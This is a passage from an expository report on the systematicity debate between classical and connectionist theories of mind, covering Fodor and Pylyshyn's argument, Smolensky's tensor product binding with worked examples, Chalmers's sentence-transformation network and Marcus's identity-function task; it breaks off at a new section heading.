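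Fodor and McLaughlin believed that classicism meets this standard. They say, in a passage quoted in Hadley's *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity* (1996), that if a classical system can represent aRb, "you cannot but meet the conditions for being able to represent bRa". Their reason is that a, R and b are constituents of aRb, and a classical system that produces an expression must also produce its constituents. But to represent bRa, a system also needs a rule that lets it put the constituents in the other order, which the restricted grammar lacks.

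Smolensky complained in 1994 that classicists obtain systematicity by building it into the definition of a symbol system. Hadley thinks this is unfair, since Fodor and his colleagues clearly had in mind algorithms that work on constituents, and artificial intelligence offers plenty of examples. But Hadley points out that symbols then yield systematicity only when combined with suitable algorithms. Connectionists are as entitled to assume suitable connection weights as classicists are to assume these algorithms.

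Aizawa makes the standard more precise with an example from astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could accommodate this by adding the assumption that the circles carrying the two planets keep in line with the Sun, which nothing else in his theory required. Copernicus's theory needs no such addition. Both planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so an observer on Earth always sees them on roughly the same side as the Sun. Aizawa calls an assumption like Ptolemy's *ad hoc*, meaning that its only motivation is to fit the data and that nobody could confirm it independently of the theory.

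*Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind* (Phillips, 2007), a review of Aizawa's book, applies the standard to an imaginary case. Suppose that networks with an even number of nodes were systematic and networks with an odd number were not. The theory that minds are networks would then fail to explain why all minds are systematic. Adding that they all have an even number of nodes would make the theory fit the facts without explaining them. By the same reasoning, the theory that minds are symbol systems does not explain systematicity, and adding that these systems have unrestricted grammars only makes the theory fit the facts.

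The standard may be too strict. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that Fodor and McLaughlin consider the wrong alternatives. A human brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either, but systematicity can still be a law about human beings. The relevant question is whether a brain or network would still become systematic if it developed in different surroundings. Chalmers therefore asks connectionists for a property that makes any network that has it systematic, and for an account of development on which networks reliably acquire that property. He thought that connectionists had supplied the property but not the account of development.

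A classicist can fairly answer that Fodor and McLaughlin were asking what follows from an architecture, and that a rewired brain may have a different architecture. But that focus on architecture also makes the restricted grammar a problem, since the grammar can change while the architecture remains classical. Chalmers's second demand seems to me the right one to make of both sides. An explanation of why children develop unrestricted grammars would give the classicist's extra assumption the independent support that Ptolemy's lacked.

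Phillips raises the more general doubt that planetary astronomy may be a poor model for cognitive science. Aizawa admits that philosophers have no definition of a good explanation and have to argue from historical cases. But scientists also explain why water freezes by describing what water is made of, and how proteins are made by describing the process. Such explanations need not show that nothing else was possible. Relaxing the standard would also help connectionists, however, because Fodor and McLaughlin had used the strict version against them.

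### Systematicity by default

Goodale and Mascarenhas defend classicism by giving up the claim that symbolic structure guarantees systematicity. They accept that a symbolic system can have gaps, but argue that a designer has to do extra work to create them. The restricted grammar must sort names into classes and mention those classes in its rule, while the ordinary grammar needs only a list of names. When somebody learns a new name, both grammars gain an entry, but the restricted grammar must also record which places the name may fill. With a collection of separate nodes, by contrast, a designer needs extra machinery to prevent gaps.

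In *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, Aizawa (2020) traces this way of thinking to the linguist Noam Chomsky. In the 1950s Chomsky argued that a theory of grammar could cover every sentence of a language and still be inadequate if it did so in a clumsy, ad hoc way. If English sentences had a maximum length, a grammar could list them all, but Chomsky thought a grammar that complex would be of little use or interest. Aizawa takes Fodor to be applying a similar test to theories of thought.

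In Aizawa's view, classicism does well on this test because it assumes that thoughts share constituents. That assumption explains both why the ability to think some thoughts depends on the ability to think others and why those thoughts are about the same things. In principle, a mind's ability to think that John loves Mary could depend on its ability to think that the cat is on the mat. Classicists need no further assumption to explain why human minds aren't like that.

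I find the default reply convincing as a comparison between the two kinds of theory, but it does not meet Fodor and McLaughlin's standard. A grammar's simplicity explains what people are like only if evolution, development or learning favours simple grammars. That is plausible, especially for a learner who has to generalise from a few examples, but it is an assumption added to the classical theory. Simplicity also does not always favour rules, as the four-sentence language showed.

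Children learn restricted rules in ordinary language. In English, "he" can be the subject of "loves" but not its object, and "him" can be the object but not the subject. People can still think both that he loves someone and that someone loves him, presumably because "he" and "him" can express the same idea, so the example does not show that thought has gaps. But it suffices to show that a restriction can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks when there is another reason for it.

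Non-classicists can also give the default reply. Suppose a network has a single operation for combining any filler with any role. Someone who wanted to keep John out of one role would have to add an exception, just as with the unrestricted grammar. The reply therefore favours architectures that have such an operation, whether or not their representations contain classical constituents.

### An explanation from category theory

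Phillips and Wilson wanted a theory that rules out unsystematic systems. They used category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. Here, the objects are sets of mental states and the maps are mental processes. They define the right set of representations by how it relates to all the alternatives, without first choosing a grammar.

They start from the mathematical idea of a *product*. For example, the inputs might be four sentences: "John loves John", "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". One map gives the lover in each sentence, and another gives the person loved. A set of internal representations can have two such maps of its own. It is a product if, for these inputs and any others with the same two kinds of map, there is exactly one way to send inputs to representations so that each representation has the same lover and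 the same person loved as its input.

This condition excludes gaps, because only a set with exactly one representation for each pairing meets it. If the set has no representation with Mary as lover and John as loved, no mapping of the inputs preserves both answers for "Mary loves John". If the set has two such representations, two mappings preserve both answers, and the condition allows only one.

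A product alone leaves two problems. The numbers 1 to 4 would also qualify as a product, given suitable maps, although 3 does not contain John or Mary. A system might also write some thoughts with the lover first and others with the lover second, and then misread them. Phillips and Wilson address these problems by adding an *adjunction*, a precise match between two constructions that run in opposite directions. One construction makes two copies of the set of names, so that both roles draw on the same names. The other forms every pair from the two copies. With this match, exactly one encoding keeps the roles consistent. If the system encodes "John loves Mary" as (John, Mary) and reads the lover from the first place, it must encode "Mary loves John" as (Mary, John).

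*Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls*, a commentary on research into great tits, states the idea more simply. Each capacity in a systematic family combines two processes, one shared by the whole family and one specific to that capacity. A mind that can combine the shared process with each of the specific ones therefore has every capacity in the family.

Phillips and Wilson (2011) argue in *Categorial Compositionality II* that classicism has another problem. A classical system needs structured representations and processes that respond to that structure, but the theory doesn't require the two to fit. If some representations put the relation first, as in "loves John Mary", and others put it last, a process that takes the first item as the relation will fail on the second kind, so classicists have to assume that all representations follow one convention.

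The category-theoretic account also covers a kind of systematicity that the usual examples leave out. In one experiment, people saw a three-letter string and a shape, and had to predict the next string. In one set of materials, a square turned NEJ into POB and vice versa, while a circle did the same with NEJ and BEJ. After mastering all eight combinations, participants received new strings and shapes that followed the same pattern. They had to guess on the first two trials because they could not yet know which role each new item had. The 48 participants averaged 2.00 errors in eight trials on one pattern and 2.67 on another, so they applied what they had learned almost perfectly. Phillips and Wilson show that after those two trials there is only one way to carry the old structure over to the new items.

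If a mind realises Phillips and Wilson's adjunction, then whenever it can think one thought about John and Mary, it must also be able to think its counterpart. But we still need an explanation of why minds realise this adjunction. Phillips and Wilson use a different adjunction for the task with strings and shapes, and suggest other constructions for parts of language in which only some combinations are possible. Choosing a construction to fit each case seems rather like choosing the unrestricted grammar.

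They reply that the choice is not ad hoc, because adjunctions are central to category theory and every element in it belongs to some object, which serves as its type. I don't think this is enough, because an idea can be central to a branch of mathematics without being a basic fact about brains. They also acknowledge asserting which elements belong together without explaining how a mind comes to group them that way.

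Independent evidence could strengthen Phillips and Wilson's case. They link products to reasoning abilities that appear at around age five, so their theory implies that younger children are not systematic in this way. They cite some support from memory tasks, but say the prediction needs a direct test. In their 2016 paper, *Systematicity and a Categorical Theory of Cognitive Architecture*, they still saw no consensus on how to explain systematicity.

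### Whether the argument proves too much

Other critics reject the inference from systematicity to classical architecture without disputing the classical explanation. According to Chalmers, Fodor and Pylyshyn first argue that networks with one node for each concept cannot have a compositional semantics, then extend the conclusion to networks with distributed representations, so that it covers all networks. But a network can implement a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can have a compositional semantics. Chalmers finds nothing in their reasoning that exempts such networks, so merely excluding them from the conclusion would not repair the argument.

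Like Lormand, Chalmers finds the argument weak where it is extended to distributed networks. If each concept has a fixed node, the network cannot record who loves whom. A symbol on a Turing machine's tape can appear on different squares at different times, and a network that implements the machine has the same flexibility. Other distributed networks can also represent a concept differently depending on its place in a sentence. Chalmers accepts that this makes compositional structure possible but does not guarantee it.

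Classicists can reply that their argument was about what explains systematicity. A network that implements a classical machine is systematic because its representations have classical structure. The premise that nodes are atomic and linked only causally is false of such a network, so the argument never applied to it. This reply removes the contradiction, but it makes the argument depend heavily on the claim that only classical constituents could explain systematicity. Chalmers finds little support for that claim in the 1988 paper. A network that was systematic without classical constituents would refute the claim, and Chalmers trained a network as a candidate counterexample.

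### Whether the inference is valid

Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, divides their argument into two claims: that the mind is classical, and that classical and connectionist architectures are incompatible. Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first by saying that classicism best explains systematicity. Antony calls this an invalid inference to the best explanation, and thinks their defence of the second claim begs the question. In Antony's view, they gave connectionists an important empirical challenge, but not a sufficient reason to conclude that the mind is classical.

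Inference to the best explanation never guarantees its conclusion, so the mere possibility of a better theory need not trouble a classicist. Aizawa's reconstruction shows that the reasoning is familiar from linguistics, where researchers prefer the theory that needs fewer special assumptions. But the strength of such an inference depends on how good the favoured explanation is and which rivals it is compared with. The restricted grammar weakens the classical explanation, and in 1988 the main rival was a network with one node for each thought. The evidence available then made classicism a reasonable hypothesis but did not establish it.

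A classicist can defend the second claim, incompatibility, by appealing to Fodor and Pylyshyn's definitions, which make it true. But the conclusion then does not apply to a network whose patterns of activity have some structure beyond their causal links.

### Whether connectionists reject structure

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, deny that connectionists ever rejected structured representations. They cite several attempts to build them into networks, including work by Geoffrey Hinton from 1981. They agree that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but they dispute the autonomy of the cognitive level, the idea that psychologists could explain thought without considering how it is implemented.

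One of Chater and Oaksford's examples is a program that adds two numbers by repeatedly taking one from the second and adding it to the first. It would need a million steps to add a million and a million. Most people can do the sum in less than a second, and neurons are too slow for that many steps in sequence, so facts about the brain rule the program out as a theory of how people add. In another example, a network represents chimpanzees and gorillas by similar patterns. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the changes to its weights automatically make it more likely to predict that gorillas do too. A classical program would need an explicit rule for this and a way of handling exceptions. Chater and Oaksford doubt that anyone could write down all the exceptions to ordinary generalisations. For example, we might expect Fred to buy a newspaper when he walks past at nine, but not on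 Christmas Day or if he is being mugged.

A classicist can accept nearly all of this. If connectionists put constituents and structure-sensitive operations into their networks, they have taken one of the options Fodor and Pylyshyn offered. Implementation may also determine how fast people think and what they infer from similar cases. But the similarity between chimpanzees and gorillas does not explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. Chater and Oaksford themselves note that the attractions of connectionism they discuss have nothing to do with structured representation.

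This reply leaves classicism with a smaller claim. Chalmers makes the point with two imaginary behaviourists, who tell Fodor and Pylyshyn that cognitive psychology must either ignore conditioning or become a mere implementation of behaviourism. Any complete psychology has to account for conditioning, but conditioning is only one part of the mind. Likewise, even if networks had to implement symbols to be systematic, perception, memory and motor control might still need a different explanation.

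## Storing roles and fillers in vectors

Smolensky answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with a vector code in which a single operation combines any filler with any role. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) wanted such a code because he thought connectionists who ignored the structure of language would probably never get beyond simple tasks. He also argued that networks that merely implemented symbolic programs would be just as brittle as those programs, even if they ran faster and coped better with faulty hardware.

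### Multiplying before adding

The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them entry by entry. If John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), then "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both sum to (4, 3). Adding vectors for the roles doesn't help. If the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0, 1), both sentences sum to (5, 4), because the total is the same whichever role each person is paired with.

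Smolensky's code multiplies each filler by its role before adding. The tensor product of a filler f and a role r, written f ⊗ r, contains every product of an entry of f with an entry of r. Here there are four products, which fit into a square with one row for each entry of the filler and one column for each entry of the role:

```
John ⊗ agent     Mary ⊗ patient     John loves Mary

    1  0              0  3                1  3
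    2  0       +      0  1         =      2  1

Mary ⊗ agent     John ⊗ patient     Mary loves John

    3  0              0  1                3  1
    1  0       +      0  2         =      1  2
```

The two results contain the same four numbers in different places, so a network can tell the sentences apart. In general, the tensor product representation of a structure with fillers f₁ to fₙ in roles r₁ to rₙ is

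f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + … + fₙ⊗rₙ

The verb is missing here only to keep the squares small. It would be a third filler with a role of its own.

A network can store role-filler bindings using one group of units for the filler, another for the role, and a "binding unit" for each pairing of a filler unit with a role unit. Each binding unit multiplies the activities of those two units and adds the product to its current activity. The network can therefore load the bindings one after another into the same binding units.

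Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that features such as *John-agent* and *John-patient* are atoms with nothing in common except their labels. In Smolensky's code, both are built from the same vector for John. A designer with 1,000 names and 50 roles chooses 1,050 vectors instead of 50,000 features, and a new name needs only one more vector to be encoded in every role. Names with similar vectors also get similar codes in any given role, so what a network learns about John as an agent tends to carry over to similar agents.

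Many earlier networks used a special case of this code, in which each role has its own unit. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, received seven letters at a time and had a separate pool of units for each position. The role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) also give each role its own unit, so John's vector appears intact in the left column of the square for "John loves Mary" and Mary's in the right.

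Smolensky's generalisation was to let a role, too, be a pattern over many units. Suppose agent is (1, 1) and patient is (1, 2). The square for "John loves Mary" becomes

```
1  1       3  6       4  7
2  2   +   1  2   =   3  4
```

Neither (1, 2) nor (3, 1) appears in any row or column of the result. Every binding unit now helps represent both John and Mary.

### Getting the fillers back

Recovering a filler from the whole is called unbinding. The simplest method is to take the dot product of each row with the role's own vector. With the original roles, the rows of "John loves Mary" are (1, 3) and (2, 1). Unbinding with agent, (1, 0), gives (1, 2), the vector for John. Unbinding with patient, (0, 1), gives (3, 1), the vector for Mary.

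This works because the two role vectors are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero. If patient is (1, 1) instead, the square is

```
1  0       3  3       4  3
2  0   +   1  1   =   3  1
```

and the same method fails. Unbinding with agent gives (4, 3), which is John plus Mary, and unbinding with patient gives (7, 4), which is John plus twice Mary. Smolensky calls this contamination "intrusion" and gives a formula for it. When a network unbinds role i, the filler of role j comes along with a relative weight of (rⱼ·rᵢ)/(rᵢ·rᵢ). Mary intrudes on the agent role with a weight of 1, as strongly as John himself, while John intrudes on the patient role with a weight of ½.

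The square still contains both fillers, but the network must use different vectors to extract them. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other, although they are not orthogonal. (With more than two vectors, linear independence means that none is a weighted sum of the rest.) Smolensky proved that if the roles in a structure are linearly independent and each has only one filler, exact unbinding is always possible. Each role has an unbinding vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with all the others. The one for agent, (1, −1), gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which form the vector for John, (1, 2). The one for patient, (0, 1), gives the vector for Mary.

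Without linear independence, this method breaks down completely. If patient were (2, 0), twice the agent vector, the square would be

```
1  0       6  0       7  0
2  0   +   2  0   =   4  0
```

No unbinding vector for agent exists, because any vector whose dot product with (2, 0) is zero also has a dot product of zero with (1, 0). No other method could recover fillers in general either, because an agent (5, 2) and a patient (1, 1) would produce the same square.

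Linear independence also limits how many roles a network can handle exactly, since n independent vectors need at least n entries each. Role vectors with two entries allow only two independent roles, so the verb cannot have a third. However, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) note in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that unbinding can still be very accurate in practice when the roles are not quite independent.

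### Two sentences at once

The condition that each role has one filler matters when a network holds two thoughts. Adding the squares for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" gives

```
4  4
3  3
```

and so does adding the squares for "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". Choosing different vectors would not help, because both pairs of sentences contain the same four bindings. This is the confusion that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in sets of features like {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}.

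One solution is to use each whole sentence as a filler and bind it to a further role, such as *first clause* or *second clause*. Since a tensor product is itself a list of numbers, a network can multiply it by another role vector in the same way. The same method also lets one sentence contain another, but each extra level multiplies the number of units by the length of the role vector. With 100 entries in each filler and 10 in each role, a simple sentence takes 1,000 units, a sentence that contains sentences takes 10,000, and one more level takes 100,000. Other vector codes, such as holographic reduced representations, keep the length fixed by compressing the product, but this introduces some interference. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major codes in this family are tensor products followed by a linear transformation.

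The other solution is to use narrower roles, such as *the one who loves Mary*. Fodor and Pylyshyn had rejected such roles because a theory would need almost as many of them as there are sentences. Smolensky can build them by multiplying a vector for the verb, a vector for the role and a vector for Mary, so they need no new basic vectors.

### A swap that works for any fillers

With the original role vectors, a network can exchange agent and patient by multiplying the square on its right-hand side by a fixed matrix S:

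```
John loves Mary        S         Mary loves John

     1  3            0  1             3  1
     2  1      ×     1  0      =      1  2
```

S turns the agent vector into the patient vector and the patient vector into the agent vector. It leaves the fillers alone, so for any f and g,

(f⊗agent + g⊗patient) S = f⊗patient + g⊗agent

This is the swap program from the start of the report, written as connection weights. It is general in the same sense, because f and g are variables and S contains nothing about John or Mary. If someone adds Ahmed to the vocabulary as (2, 5), the same S will swap him correctly. If the filler vectors had a hundred entries, the same four numbers in S would apply to each of the hundred rows.

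The swap does not depend on having a separate column for each role. When agent is (1, 1) and patient is (1, 2), a different fixed matrix does the job:

```
John loves Mary        S         Mary loves John

     4  7            1   3            4  5
     3  4      ×     0  −1     =      3  5
```

The vectors for John and Mary do not appear in the input or the output, and the network does not compute them as an intermediate step.

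However, the tensor code does not by itself force a network to treat all fillers alike. A network with four binding units at the input and four at the output has sixteen weights, and only some settings of those weights multiply only the role side. Other settings would swap John's role correctly but change Mary's vector. Here the designer has guaranteed generality by restricting the operation to roles.

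### Transforming sentences without taking them apart

Chalmers trained networks to develop both the code and the operation, which a designer had chosen in the examples so far. The networks had to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John", and back. Each sentence had three slots with five possible words in each, which gave 125 sentences of each kind.

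Chalmers used two networks. The first was a recursive auto-associative memory, a type of encoder that Jordan Pollack had invented. It worked as follows:

1. Each word began as a list of 13 numbers with a single unit active.
2. The encoder took three such lists, 39 numbers in all, and passed them through a middle layer of 13 units. It learned to reproduce all 39 numbers at the output.
3. The activity of the 13 middle units became the code for the three items together. The encoder could then use this code as one of the three items in a larger phrase.
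4. To decode a sentence, the second half of the network turned its 13 numbers back into three lists, and repeated this for any list that was itself a phrase.

The middle layer was too small to hold three word codes side by side, so the encoder had to compress them. It learned to encode and decode all 250 sentences.

The second network had 13 input units, 13 middle units and 13 output units. Chalmers trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs, giving it the compressed code of an active sentence as input and the code of the matching passive sentence as the target. He then tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence. Accuracy from passive to active was also 100 per cent.

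Chalmers concluded that a network can operate directly on a compressed structure without extracting its parts, whereas a classical program would have to extract "John" and "Michael" before moving them. He also thought the results on the 50 new sentences ruled out memorisation, since a network that had stored 75 unrelated pairs should do no better than chance on new sentences.

The result is good evidence against the view that only explicit constituents can support structure-sensitive operations, but the test of generalisation was fairly easy. The test sentences were new to the second network, but the encoder had already trained on all 250 sentences. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that Chalmers found the encoder generalised only to a limited extent when it trained on a sample of the sentences. It attributes this weakness to the codes for individual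 words and reports 100 per cent generalisation with different codes. The second network's training set, a random 75 of the 125 sentences, also almost certainly included every name in both positions, so success on the rest shows only weak systematicity on Hadley's scale.

Chalmers aimed to show that such a network could exist. He did not offer it as an account of learning, because people can form the passive without first hearing more than half of all possible sentences. The second network's middle layer may have recovered something like the individual words. The network's design doesn't require this, but one would have to examine the trained units to rule it out.

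### Two kinds of compositionality

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder gave connectionists a way to describe such codes by distinguishing two ways to build a representation from parts. In concatenative compositionality, every token of the whole contains tokens of the parts, as the printed sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John". Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for making the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from the whole.

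Kurt Gödel's method of turning formulas into numbers is functional without being concatenative. In a small version, John is 1, Mary is 3, and the code for a sentence is 2 to the power of the agent times 3 to the power of the patient. "John loves Mary" is 2¹ × 3³ = 54, and "Mary loves John" is 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Factorising 54 recovers the names, but 54 doesn't contain a 1 and a 3 the way a sentence contains words.

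The tensor code can be concatenative or only functional, depending on the role vectors. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is concatenative, because each filler's vector occupies its own column. With (1, 1) and (1, 2), it is only functional, as are the compressed codes in Chalmers's experiment. According to Chalmers, van Gelder argued that a system can have a compositional semantics without concatenation. If so, showing that thought is compositional is not enough to show that it has a classical architecture, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of a classical architecture requires the parts to be literally present.

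### Whether absent parts can do anything

Fodor and McLaughlin supplied such an argument in 1990. Writing "John loves Mary" requires writing "John", but a network can be in the state that represents John loving Mary without being in the state that represents John. In the square with rows (4, 7) and (3, 4), the vector (1, 2) is not present, although a mathematician could calculate it. Fodor and McLaughlin called such constituents imaginary, and something that isn't there cannot cause anything. The tape machine writes A because there is an A on its tape. If a network's constituents are absent, they cannot explain in the same way why it treats all its thoughts about John alike.

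They added that a vector has no unique set of parts. For example, (4, 3) is the sum of the vectors for John and Mary, but it is also the sum of (2, 2) and (2, 1). Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, answers that a string of letters can also be divided in more than one way. A classical machine divides "Jack loves Jill" into three words, rather than into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", because its builder wired it to treat spaces as boundaries. The wiring of a tensor product network likewise fixes which role vectors it uses. This answer seems sufficient, since the fillers are unique once the roles are fixed and linearly independent.

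The objection about causes is harder to answer. Smolensky gives the mature form of his reply in *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (2012). He largely accepts the premise. Only the activities of individual units and the weights between them take part in the computation, and these have no conceptual meaning of their own. Symbols belong to a higher-level description, which correctly specifies the function the network computes. He proves that this is possible for a class of functions on trees, the branching structures that linguists use for sentences. The class contains every function built by splitting trees, joining them and replacing one symbol with another. A symbolic program would carry out these operations one after another, but a network can compute the whole function with a single linear transformation. Smolensky concludes that there is "no algorithm over symbols" that describes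 how the input becomes the output.

The second swap matrix shows both the strength of this reply and its limits. A designer can derive the matrix from a symbolic recipe: unbind the agent and rebind it as patient, then unbind the patient and rebind it as agent. In numbers, the unbinding vectors are (2, −1) and (−1, 1), and the recipe is

```
(2, −1) ⊗ (1, 2)     (−1, 1) ⊗ (1, 1)        S

     2   4               −1  −1             1   3
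    −1  −2        +       1   1       =     0  −1
```

A constituent can help explain a computation without occurring in it. The constituents here explain why these four numbers in the matrix work, but when the network runs, it performs one multiplication, and John's vector never occurs.

Whether that is enough depends on what counts as a cause. If Bill had been the agent instead of John, the activities would have been different and the network would have put Bill in the patient role. Replacing a symbol on a tape would likewise change the output. If causes are whatever makes this kind of difference, the agent's identity affects the output. Fodor and McLaughlin also required a physical token of "John" that produces the effect. Chalmers's experiment suggests that structure-sensitive behaviour does not require such tokens, at least on a small scale.

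Even if a network can respond to imaginary constituents, Fodor and McLaughlin still wanted to know why systematicity is necessary. Guarini objects that they were asking about "connectionist architecture" in general, a category too loose to imply much. If the architecture is a tensor product network, with vectors for a, R and b and for each role, it can form bRa as well as aRb. This puts Smolensky in roughly the same position as a classicist who assumes an unrestricted grammar, and neither has explained why minds have the assumed system.

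Neither side persuaded the other. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) observes that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity in a non-classical way. Lormand maintained that Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion still held despite the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. Smolensky's answer to the 1990 paper was 67 pages long, and *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (McLaughlin, 1997) had room for only a partial reply.

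### Eliminativism, implementationalism and limitivism

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views of how symbols and neural networks are related:

- **Eliminativism** is the view that theories of the mind can do without symbols. A symbolic description may sometimes be a handy approximation, but it does not describe what actually happens in the brain.
- **Implementationalism** is the view that a network can behave like a symbol system only by realising one exactly. This was Fodor and Pylyshyn's position.
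- **Limitivism** is the view that networks realise symbol systems only approximately, and come closer to them as some limit is approached. The limit might involve more training, larger networks or less noise.

They trace limitivism to Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), and they favour it because of what they found inside trained language models.

A small change to the worked example illustrates limitivism. Let agent be (1, 0) as before, and let patient be (0.1, 1), so that the two roles overlap slightly. Unbinding "John loves Mary" with the agent vector now gives (1.3, 2.1), which is John's vector plus a tenth of Mary's. A network that settles on the nearest name will answer "John", but if the vocabulary also includes Joan at (1.4, 2.2), it will answer "Joan". The mistake depends on who the patient is and on which names have similar vectors, neither of which would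 matter to a symbolic program. As the overlap shrinks to zero, the mistakes disappear and the network behaves exactly like the program.

An implementationalist would regard such errors as hardware faults, like a worn key on a calculator, and would expect a list of symbols and rules to predict everything a network does apart from random noise. A limitivist expects the errors to be systematic and thinks psychologists should study them. On this view, some errors should depend on similarities between contents that the rules ignore.

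Smolensky compared the relation between his networks and symbolic models to the relation between quantum and classical mechanics. Eliminativists can object that classical mechanics is strictly speaking false, so symbolic theories of the mind may be false too. A limitivist can reply that classical mechanics is still the right tool for predicting where a cannonball will land, and that quantum mechanics explains why. Whether symbolic models deserve the same status depends on how closely they approximate the network and on whether the network's behaviour depends on that approximation.

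The word "exactly" in the definition of implementationalism applies to a system's steps as well as its results. Guarini says that a lower-level account implements a higher-level one only if the higher-level account completely and precisely describes how the system proceeds. Machine code implements a Pascal program, for instance, because the program specifies what the computer does at each stage. By this standard, a network that swaps agent and patient in one multiplication does not implement a program that takes the sentence apart and reassembles it, even if their results always match, because the network does not follow the program's steps.

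## Training networks with and without an enforced separation

The matrix that swaps agent and patient treats every filler alike because a designer made it act only on roles. Ordinary training reduces error on the training examples without imposing this restriction, so weights that work for John may fail for Ahmed. To find out how much this matters, researchers have trained networks on some fillers and tested them on others. Some have also built networks in which the part that learns the rule receives little or no information about the fillers.

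### A digit that was always zero

The simplest rule with a variable is the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued that the networks then popular among psychologists could not learn to apply even this rule to arbitrary new items.

*Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes Marcus's task. A network has five input units and five output units, one for each binary digit of a number from 0 to 31. It trains on copying the even numbers and then has to copy the odd ones. The last binary digit is therefore always 0 during training but 1 in the test.

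In *Relations between Variables* (2003), Marcus pairs each of the four-digit strings 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 with itself and asks what goes with 1111. Nearly everyone answers 1111. Some networks answer 1110, which fits the examples just as well because the last digit is 0 in all of them, but few people would think of that answer.

Marcus's claim is about what networks learn, not what they can represent. A network would copy every number perfectly if the weight from each input unit to its matching output unit were 1 and all other weights were 0, but training on even numbers does not produce those weights.

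To see why, take a four-digit network with no middle layer. The output unit for the last digit computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b

where x₁ to x₄ are the digits of the input. If the correct digit is t, training changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = η(t − y)xᵢ

and changes b by η(t − y), where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose η is 0.1 and the first example is 1010. With the starting weights below, y is 0.5 and t is 0, so the weights for the two digits that are 1 each fall by 0.05.

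```
                              w₁      w₂      w₃      w₄      b
At the start                 0.20   −0.10    0.30    0.10    0.00
After one example, 1010      0.15   −0.10    0.25    0.10   −0.05
After long training          0.00    0.00    0.00    0.10    0.00
```

The weight w₄ never changes, because each update to it is a multiple of x₄, which is 0 in every example. The other weights shrink to zero because t is also 0 in every example, so the unit learns to output 0 whatever the first three digits are. Given 1111, it outputs 0.1, but the correct output is 1.

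Meanwhile, the unit for the third digit has learned to copy x₃. This doesn't help the last unit, because the formula for changing the last unit's weights doesn't involve the third unit. The network separately learns to copy each of the three digits that varied, but it learns no general rule that it could apply to the fourth.

A middle layer would not solve the problem. The other output units would influence that layer during training, but the links from the last input unit would still always carry 0, and the last output unit's target would still always be 0.

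Marcus calls the range of inputs that training covers the "training space", and concludes that these networks can generalise within it but not outside it. A network trained on 0, 2, 4 and 8 could copy 6, or 0110 in binary, because each digit has a familiar value for its position. *Extrapolation in NLP* describes the distinction geometrically. In the five-digit task, the even numbers lie in a four-dimensional subspace, and the odd numbers are displaced from it at right angles, in a direction in which the training inputs never varied. The task is close to a test of strong systematicity on Hadley's scale, since 1 is a familiar filler that has never occupied the last position.

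### Replies to Marcus

One reply is that the task has no uniquely correct answer. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that the input units and output units are distinct, so nothing in the examples determines which output unit counts as "the same digit" as the last input unit. People find the correspondence obvious because they see both numbers written in the same way, and one could devise versions of the task that would hide it. Marcus would agree that other answers are logically possible, but he is asking why people choose this one, because a model of the mind should make the same guesses that people do.

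Another reply, which Marcus also makes, is that the result depends on how the network encodes its input. If a single unit represents the whole number, with an activity of 6 for 6 and 7 for 7, one link with a weight of 1 copies every number. Such a network always generalises, because it can only learn functions of the form f(x) = mx + b. For the same reason, it could never learn a telephone directory, where the numbers follow no rule. Marcus says this network implements an operation over a variable and so is not an alternative to one.

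*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) compares three encodings in a related task, where networks must learn patterns that depend on whether two items are identical. The networks generalised to new items, though imperfectly, when each item activated three units from a shared set. They failed completely when each item had its own unit, because new items used links that had never been active in training. The third encoding also failed.

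One can also change the links between units. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so whatever it learns about copying the third digit also applies to the last. *Extrapolation in NLP* reports that a convolutional network solves Marcus's task and can handle numbers of any length. Kopparti and Weyde (2019), in *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, trained networks to recognise whether two vectors were equal. Accuracy on new examples never exceeded 61 per cent (guessing would give 50) without special units for comparing the vectors, but was almost perfect with these units in the right place.

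These replies show that some neural networks can generalise the identity function, which Marcus had not denied. He had allowed that a network could do so if its architecture implemented symbol manipulation. In the successful networks, the designer chose an encoding or links that already treat different positions or items alike. It is debatable whether shared weights implement symbol manipulation, but they apply the same operation to different positions or items, which Marcus thought essential. Computers copy a number in a similar way, by performing the same operation on every bit.

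### A language of commands

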